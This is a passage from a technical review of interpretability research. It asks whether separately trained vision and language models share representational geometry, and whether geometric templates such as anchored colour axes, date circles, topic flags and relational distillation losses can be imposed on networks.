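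The last column gives the average calibrated alignment as a share of its value when distances don't count. Some decline is inevitable, since a stricter test can only lower the weights, but its size gives an idea of how large the mismatches are. If the logarithm of r followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16, the average weight would be 1/(1 + 0.16/τ), or 86%, 38% and 5.9% for the three values of τ. These figures are very close to what You and colleagues measured. A mean of 0.16 corresponds to a typical mismatch of about 17%, though this estimate is rough because the best pair of layers can change with τ.

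The 17% mismatch between the models is roughly as large as the differences in distance among near neighbours. On the same 1,024 pairs, Koepke and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.799 between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2, and 0.717 at ten neighbours, which is an increase in distance of about 19%. For the language model's captions, the increase is about 10%.

You et al. found that better models share more neighbours, but that this trend also flattens for both vision and language models as τ shrinks and the distance requirement tightens. They found the same pattern with cosine similarity, with distances adapted to the local shape of the data, and with video in place of images.

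They also found it at large scale, where they compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that join all the inputs into one network. Alignment fell to 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5% of its baseline for the same values of τ. You et al. conclude that models converge on global as well as local structure, but not on distances. However, the spanning tree is weak evidence about global structure, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi et al. found that such links make up about 88% of the edges that two models' trees share.

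A researcher could convert a template from one model to another with a single curve if, for example, one model's distances were always the square root of the other's. Shi and colleagues looked for such a curve in 136 pairs of vision and language models. Beyond a straight-line fit between the squared distances, the best increasing curve explained only about 0.1% of the mismatch or less in the typical pair. The remaining disagreement varies from one pair of inputs to another, and no general rule for converting distances will remove it.

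Models that share neighbours therefore don't necessarily share the distances that a metric template fixes. A template that requires only the right neighbours imposes structure that these models partly share, but one that requires exact distances would force a model to adopt arbitrary features of whichever network the template came from. A template with a tolerance of about 20% is in between.

### Larger sets of inputs

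Even the agreement about neighbours is coarser than it looks. Among 1,024 inputs, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the set, and some of them may have little in common with it. Two models can agree on them because the set contains no closer matches. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car. In a large collection, a vision model may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

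When the original 1,024 items were kept as queries but their neighbours were drawn from up to 15 million image–text pairs, the overlap between the vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. At one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours was 1% of the set, so the models agree on broad regions but not on the details within them. In a set of one million, overlap also no longer rose with language-model capability at ten neighbours, but it did at 1%.

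This doesn't contradict the earlier result. As Shi and colleagues point out, a fixed number of neighbours covers a smaller region in a larger set, so the test becomes finer. In their tests on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned images, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap fell by about a third each time the set doubled, whereas overlap due to chance alone would have halved.

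Part of the gap could arise because captions leave out much of what an image shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this with detailed captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions raised agreement between vision and language models at first, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At best, this agreement was 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on rank-based RSA. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 with only those three directions and 0.55 with all of them. Each model ordered the inputs consistently along the smaller directions, so these were not just noise, but the order differed between models.

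Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continues in newer language models. It partly does when capability is measured by text prediction or commonsense questions. When capability is measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models share no more neighbours with DINOv2 than their predecessors did, and a line fitted to the older models predicts the newer models' scores worse than a constant would.

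### Two language models

All these comparisons are between image models and text models. Someone who wants to reuse a template will more often have two language models, which agree much better. In the test with up to 15 million items, pairs of models from the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Shi and colleagues found that overlap between Pythia models with different random seeds fell by less than 1% each time the set doubled in size.

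Koepke and colleagues also compared six language models on detailed captions of ImageNet photographs. They calculated RSA separately within each class of object, so that the models couldn't score well just by telling dogs from cars. The correlations were still 0.94 to 0.98, even between models from different families.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, report much lower figures. They compared 16 language models on 10,000 sentences from the web. Rank-based RSA averaged about 0.53 across all pairs of sentences. When they included only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest neighbours in at least one model, the correlation was about 0.10 for 50 neighbours and 0.31 for 2,000.

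Chance doesn't explain the 0.53, because RSA subtracts the average distance, so its mean after shuffling is zero. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) confirms this in ten language models, with an average of 0.001 after 200 shuffles per pair. But the low local figure overstates how much less the models agree at close range. Near neighbours cover a narrow range of distances, so the same amount of noise hides more of the signal. If the range of the shared signal were a third as wide among neighbours as among all pairs, the same noise would lower the correlation from 0.53 to 0.11. Selecting pairs that are close in either model lowers it further, because this excludes pairs that are distant in both. Wu and Khosla ran an illustrative simulation with random arrangements inside each group and got a local score of −0.16.

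The two studies also differ in their models. Wu and Khosla's have at most seven billion parameters and include several small encoders such as BERT, which process text in both directions, as well as models that predict the next word. An average over such a mixed group is a poor guide to two recent models of similar design. The inputs also differ, and representations have much more to match on in a long caption than in a single sentence. Still, both studies use ranks, and even a rank correlation of 0.98 doesn't guarantee equal distances. Nobody seems to have applied the distance-weighted test of You and colleagues to pairs of language models. That test would provide the most direct evidence on whether one model could supply a metric template for another.

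Wu and Khosla also tested which changes to a sentence reduce the agreement, by giving one model the original sentences and the other a changed version. Paraphrasing lowered RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the words lowered it to 0.22. Adding or removing a negation lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. But changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" made almost no difference. Each sentence's representation was the average over its tokens, which may hide who did what to whom. A template built from such averages could match very well without fixing that distinction.

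Some of the agreement between language models doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models and 0.612 between trained ones. Two random transformers may both place sentences with the same words close together, which would give them a similar geometry before training. Calibrating against shuffled inputs doesn't reveal this similarity, because shuffling destroys it along with any learned similarity. It can be found by comparing trained models with untrained ones, provided there are enough inputs to keep chance scores low.

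### How training can settle the distances

Shi and colleagues also studied simple models in which they could prove what makes distances agree. One is a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input x to Ex and reconstructs it as WEx. Since W can undo any invertible change to E, the task doesn't determine the distances between compressed inputs.

Whether networks converge on the same geometry depends partly on how they are trained. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW at its starting value, so the random initial weights permanently affect how training stretches the representation. When Shi and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders this way, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size met their criteria for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, balances E against W and leaves only a rotation free. With weight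 decay and at least 4,096 training examples, the pairs agreed reliably on all three.

A transformer's residual stream has less of this freedom because RMSNorm rules out uneven stretches. The result is more relevant to representations that feed straight into a linear layer, such as the values in an attention head. Before using distances between such representations, it would be sensible to check that they recur in a second training run.

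The training objective can also change distances without changing neighbours. Contrastive learning trains a network to place related inputs close together. In an idealised model, Shi and colleagues prove that if one version of contrastive learning learns the squared distance D, another learns 2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))), where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, but the larger is 1.37 times the smaller instead of twice.

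Image networks trained with the two objectives did not follow this pattern. All 64 pairs failed the test even for shared neighbours, and the best increasing curve removed only 15% of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit. The theory shows that two networks can learn the same relations at different distances, but it doesn't explain the differences between large trained models.

### Circles for dates

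A template can also specify much less than a full table of distances. It might require only that the days of the year lie on a circle, with December next to January. Such shapes recur across language models. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to test for them.

The researcher chooses a shape and works out the distances it implies. For a circle, each date gets a number y between 0 and 1, and the distance between two dates is that of a straight line across the circle:

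d = 2 sin(π × min(|y₁ − y₂|, 1 − |y₁ − y₂|))

The method then fits a linear projection W from the activations to three dimensions, so that the distances between projected points match d as closely as possible. The error measure, called stress, is the squared error in the distances divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances, computed on prompts that were not used to fit W. A stress of zero means that the projected distances match the ideal ones exactly.

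In a typical prompt, three people do something on different dates and the model has to say who was first. At the end of such prompts, the dates fitted a circle best in instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, including Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Intervals such as "every day" and "every month" fell along a line with logarithmic spacing, and twentieth-century events fell along a semicircle. With random labels the stress was far higher, so the method doesn't find a shape in just any data.

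The fit is approximate. For dates, the stress in these models was between about 0.04 and 0.08 (taking the paper's logarithms as natural), which means a typical error of 20% to 29% in the distances. Competing shapes often scored almost as well. For example, when fitted to the locations of cities in one Llama model, a sphere had a stress of 0.10 and a flat map had 0.15. Tiblias and colleagues needed many repeated fits to tell which shape was best, and they suggest that a model may contain several shapes at once.

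The main reason for caution is the projection W, which can stretch some directions, shrink others and discard the rest, so a circle after projection need not be a circle in the activations. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week by seven perpendicular vectors of equal length. Every day is then equally far from every other, yet a linear projection can send these seven points anywhere, including to the corners of a regular heptagon. New prompts about the same days would land there too, so to rule this out, a researcher has to fit W on some of the labels and test it on others.

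A good fit therefore shows that a linear readout can recover the position on the circle. That is enough for a template that allows a learned affine map, and the circle's recurrence across families suggests that many models would satisfy such a template with little extra training. A good fit doesn't establish the circle's size, its orientation or how much of the variance the circle accounts for. It also doesn't establish the distances in the original space, which a relational template would fix.

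A model may have a circle in its activations without using it. Tiblias and colleagues added noise to a Llama model's activations within the fitted subspace, and accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model evidently relies on information in the fitted subspace, but noise would destroy that information whether or not it was arranged in a circle. A better-fitting circle also doesn't guarantee more accurate answers. The Qwen model had the best-fitting circle but named the right person 36% of the time, when guessing among three names would give 33%. A Llama model with a worse fit, at about twice the stress, was right 81% of the time.

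The shape also depends on the question. Tiblias and colleagues gave the models the same sentences about birthdays but changed the ending. At the last token, the dates formed a circle when the prompt asked for the oldest person, but separate clusters when it asked who was born in a particular season. A template that imposed a circle at the end of every prompt about dates would conflict with the clusters these models form for questions about seasons.

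## Can a template be imposed without matching coordinates?

Separately trained networks don't reliably learn the same distances between inputs, which are what a template fixes, so anyone who wants a particular geometry has to train for it. A training loss can impose relations between inputs without a shared coordinate system, and good evidence shows that this changes what a network learns. But reading the imposed geometry without a fitted map requires fixed coordinates. In small experiments, researchers have fixed a few coordinates with little overhead, though the network did not always use the information placed in them.

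### Relations borrowed from an untrained network

Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026), in *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, apply a relational loss before ordinary training begins. They start with two randomly initialised networks, a target and a guide that is usually deeper. They first train the target to match the frozen guide's geometry on unlabelled inputs, then discard the guide and train the target on its task. Because the guide is untrained, it can transfer only the geometry that its architecture gives to the inputs.

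The two losses tried were −log(CKA), computed on batches of 256 inputs, and DiffKNN, a smooth form of neighbour matching. For each input in a batch, DiffKNN finds the ten others with the highest cosine similarity in the guide. In the target, it standardises the input's similarities to all the others and turns each one into a probability that the two inputs are neighbours. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the guide's neighbour lists.

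Both losses first scale every activation vector to unit length, so they ignore its original length. They also ignore rotations but, unlike ordinary linear CKA, are sensitive to shifts. Neither requires the two networks to have the same width. DiffKNN is lowest when an input's ten neighbours are all equally similar to it and all other inputs are equally dissimilar. Even an exact copy of the guide would rarely reach that minimum, so the target can lower the loss by separating the guide's neighbours more sharply from other inputs, without reproducing the guide's distances.

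The table shows results with the CKA loss. The scores are ImageNet accuracy for the image networks and perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) for GPT-2.

| Target | No guide | Shallowest guide | Guide of the same design | Much deeper guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.2% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.4% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| ViT-Small | 65.6% | 65.2% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
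| ConvNeXtV2-Nano | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 76.0% |
| GPT-2-Base (perplexity) | 28.0 | 29.0 | 28.2 | 26.9 |

The comparison slightly favours the aligned networks, which had three to six passes through the data for alignment and 100 for the task, while the baseline had 101 in all. But the extra training can't explain the gains, because networks aligned to a guide with their own architecture were trained the same way and improved little. A deeper guide doesn't always help much more. With CKA, an 18-layer guide raised ResNet-10 from 60.9% to 63.7%, and a 152-layer guide raised it to only 64.0%.

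Alignment also helped when the researchers replaced the images and text with random noise, so the target was not just learning about the data. It helped most when it changed the target's geometry a lot. In one test, the target was a vision transformer that divides images into coarse patches, and the guide was one that uses finer patches. Their CKA was about 0.95 before alignment, and the CKA loss made little difference. DiffKNN, which still measured a difference between them, improved the target substantially.

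Subramaniam and colleagues give a short argument for why relations can be enough to influence training. Let H be the activations of the last hidden layer for a batch of inputs, and let V be the weights that turn them into outputs F = HV. Suppose V starts at zero:

1. The first step of gradient descent leaves the earlier layers alone, because their gradient is multiplied by V.
2. It changes V to −ηHᵀG, where η is the step size and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs.
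3. The new outputs are therefore −ηHHᵀG.

The activations enter the result only through HHᵀ, the table of dot products, so two networks with the same table would take the same first step even if their coordinates differed. The losses in the experiment don't quite guarantee equal tables, since they ignore vector lengths. The argument explains why the target begins to learn as its guide would, but not why the target ends up more accurate.

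The imposed geometry clearly affected training, and the aligned ResNets and vision transformers stayed closer to their guides throughout than ordinary networks did. But nothing maintained the geometry after the guide was removed, and the study doesn't test whether the finished network relies on the guide's neighbourhoods. A random guide also can't help interpret the network, since nobody knows what the guide's directions mean.

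### Red on the first axis

Sparse Concept Anchoring takes the other route and chooses the coordinates in advance. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested it on autoencoders that compress a colour into four or five numbers and reconstruct it. They scale the compressed vector z to unit length and add a penalty for examples labelled "red":

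1 − z·v, with v = (1, 0, 0, 0)

The penalty is zero when z points along the first axis. A second term discourages all colours from clustering together. The labels were few and noisy. Pure red received its label only 8% of the time, and each network saw about 83 labelled examples among 96,064. In the version with four numbers, about 108 further labels drew vivid colours towards the plane of the first two axes, although the experiments on red didn't require this. No labels constrained the other colours. A rotation in four dimensions is defined by six numbers. Fixing red's direction leaves three of them free, and fixing the plane as well leaves one.

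To test whether the network used the chosen direction, the researchers removed the part of z that points towards red. The mean squared error on red rose from 0.00 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the decoder produced a middle grey. The errors on lime, cyan and purple didn't change.

Deleting the axis, by setting the weights that write to it and read from it to zero, worked less well. It ruined red, but it also raised the error on cyan by 0.34, evidently because the network had placed cyan, red's opposite, at the other end of the same axis. The penalty determines where red goes but doesn't keep other colours off the axis. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore built a second version, with five compressed numbers, that pushes all colours off the axis early in training and then pulls red back onto it. Deleting the axis in that version raised the error on red by 0.34 and left cyan intact.

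These figures come from the most selective of the best models from 60 training runs. Across all 60 runs, the damage to each colour tracked its similarity to red with an average R² of 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02) for removing the direction and 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15) for deleting the axis.

Anchoring did not visibly reduce accuracy, but it made training harder. The researchers found no fixed weights for the loss terms that worked, so they had to vary the weights on a schedule. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post about the work, acknowledges that the training runs were long for such a simple model.

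An autoencoder is also a very favourable case, because all the information about a colour has to pass through four or five numbers. The decoder therefore almost has to use the anchored number. In a transformer, information can travel through many other coordinates, and attention can retrieve it again from earlier tokens.

In *SCA2*, the developer z0u is applying the method to a small transformer that completes colour-mixing equations such as "red + blue = purple". Its residual stream has 64 coordinates. About 0.12% of the equations are labelled, and each label applies to the whole equation without identifying which token is red. The anchoring penalty alone moved red to the first axis, but it also moved other colours and the other tokens in the equation towards that axis. z0u largely fixed this by adding a penalty that pushes all activations off the axis and by applying the anchoring penalty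 mainly to whichever token was already closest to it. Red then sat on the axis, orange and similar colours lay partly along it, and accuracy stayed within 0.02 of an ordinary model's.

So far this shows only that the transformer displays the chosen geometry. The experiments that remove the red direction are still to come. Another planned experiment would test whether suppressing a concept can stop the model from completing an equation but leave it able to judge whether a completed one is true.

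### A shape that the network ignored

A network's activations can match a template perfectly without the network using it. In one experiment, a five-layer classifier read numerical summaries of texts and predicted eight yes-or-no features, including whether the text involved a country. The experimenter reserved three of the 64 channels in a middle layer for this feature and chose a shape for their activations in advance. In one version, texts that involved a country had to lie on a small sphere and all others on a larger sphere around it. In another, both groups had to lie around a helix, with the country texts closer to its core. The loss fixed each group's distance from the centre or core and spread the texts over the shape, but it did not assign each text a particular position there.

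The table covers three stages of training. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The fourth column shows how far the country output moved when the experimenter replaced the three numbers of a typical "no" with those of a typical "yes".

| Shape | Training | AUC for country, read from the shape | Change in the country output | Mean AUC over all eight features |
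|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | Shape imposed | 0.9998 | 0.02 | 0.996 |
| Spheres | Network also trained to respond to the shape | 0.9997 | 3.08 | 0.980 |
| Spheres | Country also pushed out of the other 61 channels | 0.9997 | 3.50 | 0.967 |
| Helix | Shape imposed | 0.9996 | 0.04 | 0.995 |
| Helix | Network also trained to respond to the shape | 0.9940 | 1.90 | 0.974 |
| Helix | Country also pushed out of the other 61 channels | 0.9927 | 2.69 | 0.958 |

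After the first stage, the geometry was almost perfect, but the later layers didn't use it because the other 61 channels still held the same information in a simpler form. Only further losses made the network depend on the shape. In the final sphere model, setting the three channels to zero lowered the AUC for country from 0.999 to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

The large numbers in the fourth column are weaker evidence than they look, because the later stages trained the network to respond to this kind of replacement. Swapping the three numbers between real texts is a better test. It moved the country output by 4.4 for the spheres and 7.2 for the helix, with little effect on the other outputs.

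Imposing the shape also reduced accuracy more than in the colour experiments. The sphere model ranked about 0.25% of pairs wrongly across the eight features without any pressure on the shape, and 3.3% in the final model. Accuracy on country hardly changed, so nearly all of the added errors were in the other seven features.

### Sixteen flags in a language model

Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, fixed coordinates in a much larger, already trained network. They fine-tuned Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, so that 16 of the 3,072 coordinates in its residual stream act as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. Each topic has one to four coordinates, which should take a fixed positive value when the answer requires that topic and zero otherwise. The other 3,056 coordinates are free.

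Ye and Cui trained the model in two stages. In the first, they wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer. In the second, they stopped doing so and instead penalized the mean squared difference between the flags and their correct values. This penalty is a strict pointwise error, but it covers only about half a percent of the coordinates.

When Ye and Cui overwrote the flags in the finished model, its text changed to match. Asked for a funny story, the model wrote about a dog when the flags for dogs and animals were on. With animals on and dogs off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. Adding the programming flag produced a dog that learns to code. Ye and Cui give only sample completions, with no success rate over many prompts, so the flags clearly work, but we don't know how reliably.

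They argue that the model came to depend on the flags because keeping a second copy of the same information is wasteful, and that nothing in the training required it to use them. The first stage undermines the second claim. Each training text was written around a random subset of the topics, so the flags indicated from the start what the rest of the text would be about. This made the next word easier to predict, so the ordinary language-modelling loss rewarded using the flags. The country classifier had no such stage at first, which may be why it didn't use its shape.

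There is some evidence that the model lost its other copies during fine-tuning. Ye and Cui trained linear probes to detect each topic at layer 10, using all 3,072 coordinates of the original model but only the 3,056 free ones of the fine-tuned model. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 71.9%, while accuracy for finance, a topic without a flag, fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%. Accuracy for cats fell from 77.8% to 59.7%, but accuracy for programming was still 93.2%, so switching off the programming flag would not guarantee that the model had stopped representing programming.

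Fixing 16 coordinates raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.04 to 11.16, or about 1%. Perplexity was 12.04 with 64 fixed coordinates and 12.22 with 128, the latter about 11% above the original. Orientation alone shouldn't hurt a network trained from scratch, since its weights can absorb any rotation, but Phi-3-Mini was already using these coordinates for something else. Some of the damage may also come from fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of synthetic text. A model fine-tuned on the same text without flags would have shown how much.

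### Copying from one trained model to another

The colour axis, the spheres and the flags are all templates designed by hand. A template recorded from a trained language model would contain far more information, and imposing it would raise the full problem of matching coordinates. Two studies come close to testing this directly.

*Don't Retrain—Align* (Peng, Fox and colleagues, 2026) trains a new model to match an existing model's activations coordinate by coordinate. It converts Qwen3, which generates text from left to right, into a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in any order. The new model starts with Qwen3's weights, so the two start with the same coordinate system and no map between them is needed. During training, a frozen copy of Qwen3 receives the full text, while the new model receives a version with words hidden. The training objective penalizes 1 minus the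 cosine similarity between their activations at every token and layer.

The penalty raised scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts rose from 24.9% to 31.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Forcing a closer match lowered scores. Doubling the weight on the penalty reduced the smaller model's ten-attempt score to 29.3%, and the share it solved at the first attempt fell from 18.0% to 11.3%. Replacing cosine similarity with squared error, which also fixes the length of each vector, reduced the ten-attempt score to 25.0%, removing nearly all of the gain.

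Peng and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies in the geometry of the activations, not their size. But this geometry is not relational, because a rotated copy of the original model would have a cosine similarity near zero with the original and incur almost the full penalty. The method works because the two models shared coordinates from the start. It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from preserving a geometry, because the original model receives the words that the new one has to predict. Matching its activations therefore gives the new model extra information about the right answer at every layer.

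Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*, tested relational losses between trained models of different widths. The teacher was BERT-large, fine-tuned on each task, and the student was a BERT-base with half its layers removed. They aligned one student layer with the teacher's middle layer. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical; in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another; and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same thing. Guessing scores about 0 on CoLA, 50 on RTE and 68 on MRPC.

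| What the student learned from | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 51.0 | 61.7 | 81.6 |
| Labels and the teacher's outputs | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and CKA with the teacher | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and Procrustes distance to the teacher | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
| CKA alone | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.3 |
| Procrustes distance alone | 11.9 | 56.3 | 68.3 |

Procrustes distance gave the best results on all three tasks, though it beat CKA on RTE by only three of the 277 test pairs. In a second experiment, with a 13-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.3-billion-parameter student, the relational losses performed almost equally well. On one set of instructions, CKA, the difference between dot-product tables and Procrustes distance scored 11.00, 11.07 and 11.11 on a scale of 0 to 100.

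Bhattarai and colleagues call the results in the last two rows disastrous and conclude that geometry alone can't make a model give the right answers. But these results were inevitable, because a loss on a hidden layer sends no gradient to the layers above it, so the student's output layer was never trained. A fairer test would fit a new output layer to the aligned activations and measure its accuracy.

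An experiment on synthetic data shows more clearly that CKA can fail as a training loss. The template was a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors in 1,000 dimensions, and the researchers optimised vectors in 500 dimensions to match it. Training on CKA brought the score almost to its maximum, but many of the vectors stopped being nearly perpendicular. Training on Procrustes distance or on the difference between dot-product tables kept far more of them nearly perpendicular.

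Many researchers avoid the need for matching coordinates by training a projection along with the student. *GoiBERT* (2026), a family of compact Vietnamese language models, uses a separate projection from 384 to 768 coordinates for each layer. Like any learned linear map, these projections allow the student's distances to differ from the teacher's.

All three projects measure success by the student's task performance. None of them tests whether a probe, steering vector or sparse autoencoder from the teacher works on the student. No one seems to have run a full test yet, which would take two independently trained language models, impose the geometry of one on the other, and check whether such tools transfer.

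### A known shape in an unknown position

For interpretability, the main drawback of a relational constraint is that it doesn't fix which directions in the layer the template occupies. Each trained network therefore needs its own alignment map, which further training may make outdated. The map is easy to fit because the template's inputs provide the necessary pairs.

Fixed coordinates remove the need to fit a map between networks. Fraser and Wielopolski could remove red from all 60 autoencoders with the same vector, although the networks started from different random seeds. When steering vectors are moved between ordinary networks without a map, there is no such common direction to rely on. The example is tiny, but it is the most direct evidence that a chosen coordinate can replace a fitted map.

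Shared relations alone are unlikely to produce shared coordinates, even within one network. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) studies models trained on two artificial languages with the same underlying structure. That structure was enough to give the two languages similar geometries. But a probe trained on one language worked on the other only if the models' training text sometimes mixed the two, and how well it worked depended on how often the text mixed them and how much text there was.

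Assigning a concept to a location doesn't guarantee that it is represented only there. Cyan shared red's axis, the country classifier kept a second copy, and Phi-3-Mini still represented programming outside its flags. Such copies aren't a problem for a monitor that only reads a flag, as long as the flag stays accurate. But someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability by deleting a coordinate also has to search the rest of the layer for copies. Relational constraints don't rule out copies either.

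The evidence for fixed coordinates comes from very small templates, covering one colour, one yes-or-no feature or five topics. Ye and Cui's perplexity figures suggest that a pretrained model's performance worsens quickly once a template fixes more than a few dozen coordinates. A relational loss can cover a whole layer because it lets the network keep its own orientation.

The two approaches could also work together. Suppose a relational loss holds the seven days on a regular circle around a known centre, and a pointwise loss fixes only Monday and Tuesday. This determines the positions of the other five days. Measured from the centre, Wednesday's position must be 1.247 times Tuesday's, minus Monday's, where 1.247 is twice the cosine of a seventh of a turn. The same rule gives each later day from the two before it. In general, a template that spans r dimensions needs r independent fixed points.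 A circle of 365 dates therefore needs only two, but a template that spans all 4,096 dimensions of a layer would need 4,096.
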